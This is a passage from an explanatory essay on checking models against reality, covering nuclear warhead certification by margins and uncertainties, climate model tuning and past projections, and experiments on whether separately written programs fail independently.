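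The laboratories have used the method this way. Eardley and colleagues report that most of the failure modes they heard about had ratios between 2 and 10. One component's ratio was unsatisfactory, so its designers planned a change that would greatly raise it but slightly lower another part's.

### Why 1.3 can mean several things

The ratio depends heavily on conventions. Goodwin and Juzaitis add the uncertainties together instead of squaring them, which assumes that everything could go wrong at once. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, so they need only a result above zero. The same invented gate then gives these ratios:

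| Method | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Simple addition | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| Square root, with U subtracted from M first | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The gate fails under simple addition and narrowly passes under the other two methods. Livermore staff admitted to GAO that their own way of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for each gate, partly because the ratio might lead the Defense Department to think the method was more formal than it was. GAO also criticized the laboratories for requiring the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" without defining the word.

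Even with an agreed formula, people can mean different things by U. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, requested by Congress and published in 2009, called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". But its chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* found that the laboratories had no accepted rule on whether U stood for one standard deviation or two. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.3 means about a 10% chance of missing the threshold when U is one standard deviation, and about 0.5% when it is two. The errors may not follow a bell curve, and an unexpected defect could produce a much larger error than the curve allows.

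Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) defended the differences between the laboratories, telling GAO that reaching the same answer by different methods increases confidence. That is a fair reason to use different calculations, but defining the same symbol differently only makes the results harder to compare.

### From separate gates to a whole warhead

A president presumably wants to know the chance that the warhead will work, which the ratios don't provide. Suppose there are ten gates and a 99% chance of passing each. If the gates are independent, the chance of passing all ten is about 90%. If a single error, such as a wrong value for a property of plutonium, would cause failure at all ten, the chance is still 99%. Performance at one gate may also affect performance at the next, which complicates the calculation.

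GAO reports that in 2004 NNSA's scientific advisers saw no evidence of any method, "even in principle", for calculating the overall probability. The laboratories replied that they don't try to calculate it. They check each gate separately, and experts make the overall judgment.

The list of gates is therefore very important, because the method can't produce a low ratio for a gate that nobody has listed. The National Research Council found that the list was incomplete and that the yearly assessment still made only limited use of QMU. Goodwin and Juzaitis had called such unknown problems the most daunting, and relied on peer review and red teams to find them. Eardley and colleagues warned against letting the fear of unknown problems stop the work, since anyone can raise that fear against anything short of new nuclear tests. They thought designers already understood nearly everything about these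 weapons qualitatively, and worried more about what would happen when the older designers retired.

*Use of the QMU Methodology* also found weaknesses in the laboratories' simulations. In practice the laboratories did not estimate the errors from their grids, and even the largest computers could not run the best physics models on grids fine enough to make those errors negligible. Four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", represented physics that nobody understood in detail. Users set the knobs to match old nuclear tests, so the settings could also compensate for a grid error or a coding mistake. The modellers might then attribute a mismatch to the wrong piece of physics.

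The laboratories have had more than fifteen years to act on these findings. Miller reports that they have replaced some adjustable parameters with models based on measurements. They have also solved a puzzle from the 1960s, in which simulations of nuclear tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest they have fixed, because most of the results are classified.

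### How long plutonium lasts

Plutonium ageing is a good case for judging the method, because scientists can measure much of it without a nuclear explosion. Every US warhead contains a *pit*, a plutonium core that helps start the explosion. Most pits are at least 30 years old, according to a later GAO report, also called *Nuclear Weapons*. Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the metal around it.

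JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which a given weapon has lost an unacceptable amount of margin. The lifetime therefore depends on the metal, the warhead and how much the analysts know. If ageing lowers the invented gate's value of 130 by 0.1 units a year and the uncertainty is 12, the ratio of margin to uncertainty takes 180 years to fall to 1. With an uncertainty of 23.3, it takes 67 years, although the plutonium ages at the same rate.

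In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON reviewed the work and put the minimum at 100 years for most types, as Arms Control Wonk (2006) reported. Experiments up to 2010 found no harmful changes in plutonium as old as that in the stockpile, partly because the metal repairs some of its own damage. Some effects began to appear after 2010, and in 2021 NNSA started a ten-year research plan.

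Halfway through that plan, JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed changes give no reason to doubt present performance. This agrees with the 2006 estimates but doesn't confirm a lifetime of a century. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA published only the study's summary. The finding may be awkward for NNSA, which is spending heavily on new pit factories.

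JASON expects updated estimates of margins and uncertainties by 2030, but some of the most useful subcritical experiments depend on a machine that is behind schedule. JASON also warns that statistical studies of old data collected for other purposes are "multivariate, difficult, and risky". It wants outside experts to review such studies rigorously before officials rely on them.

The measurements are direct evidence of changes in the metal, but the claim that a measured change hardly affects the explosion comes from simulations. The dispute over testing is about how far to trust those simulations.

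### Simulations without a record

In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, Los Alamos scientists Hopkins and Sharp (2019) argue that nobody has tested those simulations on today's warheads, which have aged and had some of their parts replaced. Nearly all the archived tests used newly made devices, so a simulation may reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of these changes.

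Hopkins and Sharp argue that small changes can have large effects in a strongly nonlinear system, especially one that designers optimised tightly to save weight and space, so they are not reassured by the usual answer that the changes are small. They accept that good predictive simulations may be possible, but they think the only unequivocal way to show that a simulation can predict is a record of correct predictions, and that for warheads in their present state such a record requires nuclear tests. Without those tests, they say, the standard has dropped from having direct evidence that a weapon works to having no evidence that it doesn't.

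Mark Schneider repeated this argument in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (2025), and compared stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it. Miller replied two months later that the laboratories regularly predict how ageing warheads will perform. They measure the effects of age directly where they can, as with high explosives, or use scaled experiments where the physics allows it. Then they compare the uncertainties with the margins.

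Miller's reply describes how the laboratories make predictions, but it doesn't really answer Hopkins and Sharp's question about how anyone finds out whether those predictions are right. The experiments can check many of the steps, but none checks the final result for an aged warhead.

Miller argues more convincingly that the tests were never numerous enough to certify a weapon statistically. Almost no stockpiled weapon ever exploded in a test that resembled its intended use, and each test covered only one set of conditions, so experts always had to extend the results by calculation and judgment.

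How much a second warhead improves the chance of success depends on the kind of failure. *Use of the QMU Methodology* compares two hypothetical stockpiles. In the first, manufacturing differences cause a random 10% of the warheads to fail. In the second, the warheads are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that they all fail because scientists are wrong about some property of the materials. Using two warheads instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 99% in the first stockpile, but leaves it at 90% in the second.

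The second stockpile, however, needs far fewer tests. Ruling out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence in the first stockpile would take 29 successes in a row, which supports Miller. In the second, one successful test would show that all the warheads work, at least under the conditions of the test. Hopkins and Sharp worry mostly about hidden faults that a whole type of warhead might share, so a few tests could be quite informative about them.

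Miller thinks a test would hardly reduce the risk, because the assessed risk is already minimal. But that assessment depends partly on the simulations whose reliability is in dispute.

To estimate how often the experts had been wrong, Eardley and colleagues informally asked people at the laboratories how many nuclear tests had surprised them. The answers suggested about 24 out of nearly 1,200, or 2%. Eardley and colleagues thought this probably overstated the risk for modern warheads, which designers had analysed more carefully than earlier ones. They also proposed that an independent historian do a proper count.

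A rate of 2% is reassuring, but it comes from a period when the experts got regular corrections from explosive tests. Miller recalls joining a design group in 1974 whose device did not perform as anticipated. The device was based on new concepts that the available design tools could not handle. He took over the group, and within about four months it designed, built and successfully tested a replacement. The designers were capable, but they learned from an explosive test that their tools had failed.

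### One model for many old tests

Miller's strongest evidence is that the simulations now need far less adjustment. A single model can often match all the tests of a broad category of warheads without significant retuning. This is much harder than fitting each test separately. Almost any model can be made to fit one measurement by adjusting one parameter, but a wrong model will probably miss some results if the same setting has to fit twenty different devices.

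The fit is still not a blind prediction, because the modellers already know the results of the old tests. Miller says describing the whole archive with a single approach remains "beyond the state of the art". Hopkins and Sharp's objection also applies however well a model fits the archive, because the archive consists almost entirely of tests on new devices.

Miller also cites fusion ignition at NIF as a success for the same approach, which is reasonable as long as the ten years of failed predictions before it also count.

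Miller estimates that computers are about ten million times as powerful as they were thirty years ago. Livermore's El Capitan was the fastest in the world when it was inaugurated in January 2025, and it performs more than 1.7 quintillion calculations a second. A machine like this can reduce the numerical errors that worried the National Research Council, because it allows finer grids and many more runs, but it can't provide measurements of an aged warhead exploding.

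AI can't supply the missing measurements either. Livermore's ignition forecasters used a neural network to imitate a slow simulation, and in January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from all three laboratories. These tools may help people write code or search through designs faster, but a design that an AI proposes needs the same evidence as one from a human designer.

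That evidence will matter more as designs change. Miller compares the warheads refurbished so far to a restored 1980s Chevrolet, but says the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested. He thinks these designs are still within a well-tested range. The National Research Council agreed that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test if it was close enough to old ones, and told them to find ways to measure closeness. Without such a measure, experts have to judge whether a design is close enough.

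### Who checks the experts

Schneider also charges that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories have developed vested interests. The assessments are classified, so outsiders can't check this directly. Nobody has asked for a nuclear test in three decades, which one would expect if the warheads are sound, but also if the directors are deterred by the consequences of asking.

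The people who decide whether a test is necessary do have a motive not to ask for one. Miller, who is arguing against testing, calculates that the 1985 testing budget would be about $1.65 billion in today's money, and thinks a new programme would cost substantially more. NNSA's entire budget for research, testing and engineering is $3.28 billion, and he expects that a return to testing would "decimate" the present work.

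Miller has a stake of his own because he ran both Livermore and the programme that built NIF. However, in March 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing, so he has changed his mind over the years. The rival laboratory also has some incentive to find its competitor's mistakes.

Miller mentions only in passing that there may be many assessments but there is only one set of data. This leaves a gap in the review process. A red team can catch a bad calculation or a weak assumption, but if the measurements leave out something important, every reviewer works from the same incomplete data.

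Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories. He asks whether the people judging the warheads understand what they don't know. He thinks a few demonstration tests would increase that overconfidence, because they would probably succeed. An ambitious test programme, in which difficult new designs sometimes failed, would teach designers humility, but he doesn't think it is worth the cost.

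It seems odd to object to a test because it would probably succeed. If designers commit to a prediction for an aged warhead and it comes true, they deserve some extra confidence. But Miller is right that a few easy successes would be little evidence of how well the designers handle harder problems, and people might well read too much into them.

He does support a full outside review with access to the classified evidence. The last such review was in 1999. John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, had suggested something similar in his reply to Hopkins and Sharp, published in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*. Browne agreed that tests would increase technical confidence but feared that other countries would follow. In the same collection, the retired admiral Robert Monroe called for tests to resume immediately.

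### The order to resume testing

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought the president meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements from the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the question.

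Experts who spoke to Defense News the following week agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would do the same and could catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). This strategic argument doesn't address Hopkins and Sharp's doubts about the simulations. A country could reasonably accept some uncertainty about its own warheads to stop its rivals from learning more about theirs.

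The order's practical meaning remained unclear in the autumn of 2026. In September the Wall Street Journal still described fusion experiments as a way to check warheads without resuming explosive tests. On 30 September NNSA set off an underground blast in Nevada, which it says used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the blast with allegations that China is testing in secret. The blast may help the United States catch other countries testing, but it provided no data on how an old American warhead would perform.

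## Climate models tested against the past and against old projections

Climate modellers have only one planet to test their models against, whereas weapons designers can compare their codes with about a thousand past explosions. An engineer can put a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, change the wing angle and measure again, but climate modellers can't rerun the twentieth century with less carbon dioxide. They must also wait more than fifty years to check a projection of the temperature in 2080.

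Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, contrast this with hurricane forecasting, which uses almost the same equations for the atmosphere. Forecasters test their models against many storms and keep the parametrizations that do best. Climate modellers can't wait for repeated trials. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, add that slow natural swings in the oceans can produce trends lasting decades, while satellite records are only about 45 years long. Modellers have therefore relied heavily on checking separate processes, such as how clouds form. To test a whole model, they use the past or projections old enough to check.

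### Matching a record that modellers have already seen

In a *hindcast*, modellers usually start the simulation in 1850, feed in the recorded greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other drivers, and compare the simulated climate with the measured one. Most models reproduce the rise in global temperature. This is not strong evidence for the models, because the modellers knew the measured temperatures while building them.

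*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) explains how that knowledge enters the models. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, but the figure is uncertain by at least a few watts, and an error of one watt typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Modellers therefore adjust uncertain numbers, such as how fast ice crystals fall out of clouds, until the energy entering the simulated planet balances the energy leaving it at a realistic temperature. Of 23 modelling centres that answered a poll in 2014, 22 said they made such adjustments.

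The centres disagreed about whether to use the warming of the past century as a target too. For 35% it was very important or decisive, while 30% ignored it. A simplified formula shows why this matters:

ΔT ≈ F / R

Here ΔT is the warming and F is the *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles, most of which cool the planet) and other drivers. R is the number of watts per square metre that each degree of warming sends back to space or into the deep ocean. On average, the models had a forcing of about 1.7 in 2003 and an R of about 2. The second model in this table is invented, and its aerosols cool the planet more:

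| Model | Forcing in 2003 | R | Warming by 2003 | Warming when forcing reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.85 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Stronger aerosol cooling | 1.2 | 1.41 | 0.85 °C | 2.8 °C |

The two models have identical hindcasts but differ by 40% once greenhouse gases dominate. Something like this may have happened in practice. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with a more sensitive climate tended to have smaller forcing, which made their hindcasts more alike than they should have been. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

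Hourdin and colleagues also describe a model from the US laboratory GFDL that warmed too little over the century because its aerosols brightened the clouds too much. Tests on the finished model showed that its developers could have matched the observed warming more closely by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. But that size was smaller than observations support, so the change would have improved the hindcast by making the cloud physics less realistic.

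In *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny* (2016), Judith Curry, a climate scientist and frequent critic of the models, quotes modellers who wrote that the century's warming had "effectively lost its purpose as a model quality measure", because a model that failed to reproduce it would probably never be published. A modeller at RealClimate, a commentary site run by climate scientists, replied that most groups do not tune precisely to the warming trend, but agreed that they should document what they do. The distinction may not help much, because a group that never tunes to the trend can still stop adjusting its model once the trend looks right.

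Hindcasts are better tests of a model when they cover patterns that are hard to tune. Simpson and colleagues note that even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted that the Arctic would warm more than the rest of the planet and the land more than the sea. Adjusting the global energy balance does not easily produce such patterns. Some errors also remain despite every attempt at tuning, such as a spurious second band of tropical rain over the Pacific.

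### Can anyone find the faulty part?

In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that when a climate model goes wrong, its developers cannot tell which part is responsible. O'Loughlin (2023) sets out their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The parts of a model constantly exchange results during a run, so its behaviour comes from their interaction. Developers also design each new part to work with the existing ones and add quick fixes that suit the model as it stands, and later parts come to depend on those fixes. Lenhard and Winsberg pointed to large projects that had compared many models and failed to explain most of their differences.

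O'Loughlin replies that scientists do trace errors. In one case from 1995, researchers compared 15 atmosphere models and found that some implied that the ocean carries heat northwards across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the simulated clouds, and when they recalculated the flow using measured cloud effects instead, the direction was correct. More recently, scientists at NCAR, the US centre for atmospheric research, found that their model produced unrealistic surface temperatures when they used new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced most of the problem to the code that produces clouds.

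He also thinks the failed comparisons have a simpler explanation. The first big project, which began in 1989, involved 31 groups whose models differed in many ways, and no one person knew how all of them worked. A group can run its own model 300 times, but it can't easily do that with other groups' models.

The examples show that tracing is possible, but it has limits. If swapping one part changes the result, this shows that the part matters in that model, with everything else as it is. The replacement may work only because it cancels an error somewhere else. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), a conference abstract on NCAR's model CESM2, describes a puzzling case of this kind, in which several new models had more realistic clouds than before but their sensitivity to carbon dioxide looked less realistic.

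### An ice age that was far too cold

Scientists measure that sensitivity as the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In CESM2 it was above 5 °C, higher than most other evidence suggested. The warming since 1850 could not be used to tell whether this was wrong, for the reason in the table, so a team led by Jiang Zhu at NCAR tested the model against a much larger change in climate.

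About 20,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held roughly a third less carbon dioxide than in 1850. Chemical traces in sea-floor sediments and other indirect evidence suggest that the planet was about 5 to 7 °C colder than in recent centuries. In 2021 Zhu's team reported that the climate model CESM2 simulated cooling of more than 11 °C for this period. The team had already found that the model's simulation of the early Eocene, a warm period around 50 million years ago, was much too hot.

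The team then put older versions of the cloud code back into the model one at a time and traced the excess cooling to the new treatment of cloud droplets and ice. A limit on the number of ice particles in clouds was inappropriate. Removing it and calculating the cloud processes in shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cooling. The sensitivity fell to about 4 °C, and the revised model still reproduced twentieth-century warming well.

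This is probably the best answer to Lenhard and Winsberg, because the repair corrected a recognisable fault instead of adjusting a number until the temperature matched. The ice age was a useful test partly because modellers seldom tune to it. It has become calibration data for the revised model, so a good match no longer counts as an independent success. Measurements of the ice age climate are also indirect, and clouds in a colder world may not respond to change as they will in a warmer one.

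### Projections that have come due

A model cannot have been tuned to warming that happened after it was published. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues collected 14 projections from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They compared each projection with measured global temperature from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

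Ten of the 17 projections matched measurements, meaning the difference between the projected and measured trends was within the 95% uncertainty range. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

But a projection can fail because its makers misjudged future emissions. RealClimate (2019) mentions old projections that assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, well above the real figure of about 414. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given forcing:

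Implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

ΔF is the change in forcing over the period, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 1.85 °C. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

The best-known example is a projection that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988 and presented to Congress. He gave three emissions scenarios and called the middle one, B, perhaps the most plausible. Under B, his model projected 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, the family of gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing. That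 is within the uncertainty, so the projection passes. Part of the 21% may come from comparing air temperatures everywhere in the models with a measured record that uses water temperature at sea, which typically makes the models' trends about 7% higher.

The adjustment seems fair for testing the physics. Someone who simulates the heated bar assuming the water boils at 100 degrees, and then learns that the water boiled at 95, should correct the input before concluding that the model is wrong. But the adjusted score does not show that Hansen predicted the temperature of 2017, since that also required predicting emissions.

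The adjustment can also make a successful projection fail. Several models from the 1970s matched the measured warming because two errors cancelled. They left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small. One of these projections, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, passes the simple test but fails the adjusted one.

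However, the rise from ten to 14 makes the improvement look bigger than it was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. Nobody knows the real forcing precisely, especially the part due to aerosols, so the adjusted comparison has wider error ranges, which make it easier for a projection to pass. The adjustment also assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing, so it breaks down for Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing levels off after 2000 but the ocean keeps warming.

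The 17 projections are not independent of one another. Three are Hansen's scenarios from a single model, and all 17 concern the same quantity on the same planet. The early successes are impressive because "no warming" was a serious alternative in 1970, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades. By 2001, however, a forecaster could have done fairly well by extending the recent trend in a straight line.

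### Has the world now warmed faster than projected?

Hausfather and colleagues' comparison ended in 2017, and the years since have been hot. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) puts 2025 at about 1.44 °C above pre-industrial levels, the second or third warmest year on record. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, reports warming of 0.23 °C per decade since 1984. Hansen's scenarios A, B and C projected 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 °C per decade, so scenario B's warming rate is about 26% too high over this longer period.

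Hausfather has also compared newer models with the record up to 2025, in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Models run around 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly, but most of that period is hindcast. For trends that begin after about 2003, which are nearly all forecast, the measured warming is faster than in 95% of the runs. Models from around 2011 have also warmed too slowly over the past 18 years. The newest generation fits recent decades better but warms too fast over the whole period since 1970.

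The world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the last 15 years, but the period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño, the two phases of a natural Pacific cycle. Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell whether the older models were wrong. He recalls the supposed pause in warming between 1998 and 2012, when critics said the models predicted too much warming. Changes in how ships and buoys measured the sea explained part of that pause, natural variation explained more, and the gap between the models and observations largely vanished.

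A model can match surface temperature well and still miss much of the heat going into the ocean. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* reports that the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet gains heat, rose from an average of 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–18 to 1.12 in 2013–25. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, a 2025 paper by Thorsten Mauritsen and others found that the imbalance was almost double what models had predicted. They suspect that the planet is reflecting less sunlight, and that the models misrepresent aerosols or the pattern of ocean temperatures.

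Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, judged climate models against records of both temperature and energy imbalance. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that the team found natural variation had held down measured warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier studies had used to grade models. The team's best estimate of the short-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. Gyuleva said the result needed confirmation from other evidence, and Drew Shindell of Duke University was not yet convinced that trends in radiation are a good way to grade models.

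In April 2026 Hansen, who expects a high climate sensitivity, again made a public forecast, predicting that the year was on track to be the hottest on record. In a later post, *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, he contrasted this with Hausfather's 2 June estimate of a 26.6% chance. A single year's temperature depends so much on El Niño that neither outcome would be strong evidence about sensitivity.

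### Where the models get the trends wrong

Climate models can reproduce the global average and still get regional trends wrong. Simpson and colleagues reviewed dozens of comparisons between simulated and measured trends, and found the clearest failure in the tropical Pacific. In most models, the eastern side warms more than the western side, but since 1979 the western side has warmed more. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend in this east-west difference as large as the central estimate from measurements, and only 20 had one as large as the lowest estimate.

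Models also simulate warming in the Southern Ocean, whose surface has cooled slightly, and a decline in Antarctic sea ice, which grew until it retreated suddenly in recent years. In the models, humidity rises over dry regions, but measurements show no rise on average. The models do not reproduce the strengthening of winter winds over the North Atlantic since 1951 or the associated changes in European rainfall. In the tropics, the contrast between wet and dry regions has grown more than in most simulations. These failures matter to anyone planning a reservoir, who needs to know the rainfall in one river basin rather than a global average.

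When a climate model disagrees with measurements, its response to greenhouse gases may be wrong, or its natural swings may be too small. The fault may also lie in the drivers fed into the model, the measurements or the method of comparison. Simpson and colleagues give examples in which the model turned out not to be the main problem. Researchers once thought that severe winter cold was increasing in the Northern Hemisphere, while models showed a decrease. The increase disappeared when researchers accounted for changes in measurement locations. Models also used to miss a weakening of summer storms, but new aerosol estimates may have fixed that.

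Some mismatches also reflect chance and publication bias, because researchers who check hundreds of trends will find a few by luck, and a mismatch is easier to publish than a match. Chance is unlikely to explain the Pacific mismatch, since so few model runs come close to the observations. Proposed explanations include errors that spread north from the Southern Ocean and errors that start in the tropics, where models already get average temperatures wrong. The mismatch also matters for estimates of global warming, because models that show more warming in the eastern Pacific tend to show more warming for the whole planet.

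Agreement with observations can also be misleading. In an earlier generation of models, the runs that matched the observed loss of Arctic sea ice simulated too much global warming.

These mismatches became a political issue in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy published a critical report by five scientists, including Curry, John Christy and Steven Koonin. They argued, among other things, that models show more warming than has been measured. Some of their examples are uncontroversial. Simpson and colleagues agree that most models produce too much warming in the tropical troposphere, the lowest 15 kilometres or so of the atmosphere, and that the hottest days in the American Midwest have warmed less than in most models. They attribute the tropospheric mismatch to a mixture of natural variation, faulty drivers, measurement errors and, in some models, too high a sensitivity, and the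 Midwest mismatch to natural variation and more intensive farming.

A claim about the stratosphere, the layer above, was based on wrong data. In a talk, Koonin showed a graph in which the lower stratosphere over the tropics had warmed by about 0.27 °C per decade, and said that the models were fundamentally wrong about how the atmosphere warms. RealClimate's *Koonin's Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026) describes a reply by Benjamin Santer and colleagues, who found that the measured trend was within 0.1 °C per decade of zero and agreed with the models. Christy confirmed the error in the graph's data. The department's report made similar claims but did not include the graph. RealClimate is a party to the dispute, but Christy's admission is strong evidence because he is one of Koonin's co-authors.

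The corrected comparison only weakly supports the models at that height, because they simulate hardly any trend there. Higher up, both the models and the satellites show clear cooling, which is much stronger evidence for the models. Neither result resolves the mismatch in the troposphere.

### Learning from the spread between models

Nobody can test a projection for 2100 directly, so some researchers look for something measurable today that correlates with it. They plot a present-day quantity X against a future quantity Y, with one point for each model. If the points lie close to a line, the researchers measure X on the real Earth and use the line to estimate Y. The relationship is called an *emergent constraint* because it appears only when many models are compared.

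Williamson and colleagues give snow as an example. Warming melts snow, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, and that causes more warming. Models differ almost threefold in the strength of this effect over the coming century. The same effect occurs every spring, when satellites can measure it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spring strength ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 across the models and that each model's future strength is about the same as its spring strength. If satellites measure 0.9 ± 0.1, the future value is probably close to 0.9, and the range has shrunk by four-fifths. The real relationship between spring and future strength has held in three successive generations of models.

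The physics is nearly the same in both cases, which is a good reason to expect the relationship to hold. Other constraints have weaker physical support, and a researcher who tries enough quantities will find some that correlate by chance.

A relationship found in one generation of models can be checked against the next, which wasn't used to find it. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity, nearly all involving clouds, on the models that were then new. Almost all the relationships weakened, many of them by a lot, and the resulting ranges for sensitivity were on average 51% wider. Schlund's team thought the main cause was probably the new models' different treatment of clouds, and that some of the original relationships may have been accidents of a small sample.

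A line that passes this check still describes only the models, so researchers have to assume that the Earth lies on it too. If every model leaves out the same process, the line can fit them all perfectly and still give the wrong answer for the Earth.

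## Whether separately written programs fail separately

If engineers can't check a program's answers, they can ask a second team to write another program for the same job and compare the two. Suppose each program fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of the first program makes a failure of the second no more likely, both fail on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

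or one input in a million. Agreement between the programs would then be very strong evidence.

Now suppose that 1% of the inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000. But even if the two teams have never met, both programs can fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of the inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if all inputs were equally hard.

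Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the general rule in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Then, averaging over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. An input is hard here if programmers tend to get it wrong, whether because the mathematics is difficult or because they all learned the same bad habit. In the example, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.000099.

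Engineers borrowed the idea of running several versions of a program from hardware, where spare parts help because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software, which fails because of design faults, does not automatically get the same benefit. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separate programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by comparing their outputs on many inputs without working out the right answers, which only works if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

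### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results along the way. After passing 200 random tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

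Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. From each program's failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated that if failures were independent, two or more programs should fail on the same input about 126 times in the million, with a standard deviation of 11. This actually happened 1,255 times, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

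About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine barely changes, so two different angles can look equal after rounding. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

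In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. An outside team, such as the rival laboratory that reviews a US warhead, can therefore repeat the first team's mistakes. Professional experience did not prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other programs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked what they had found difficult. Another possibility is that compilers and testing catch most random slips but miss errors caused by common misconceptions. If so, the faults that remain in a well-tested program are the ones another team is most likely to share.

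### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students attacked the study. They called the programming casual, the problem too small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. They also said their own experiments had produced different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. Knight and Leveson's programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one UCLA experiment, though the inputs there may have been chosen for difficulty. A team that included one of the critics analysed a NASA experiment with 20 programs,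 which used a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

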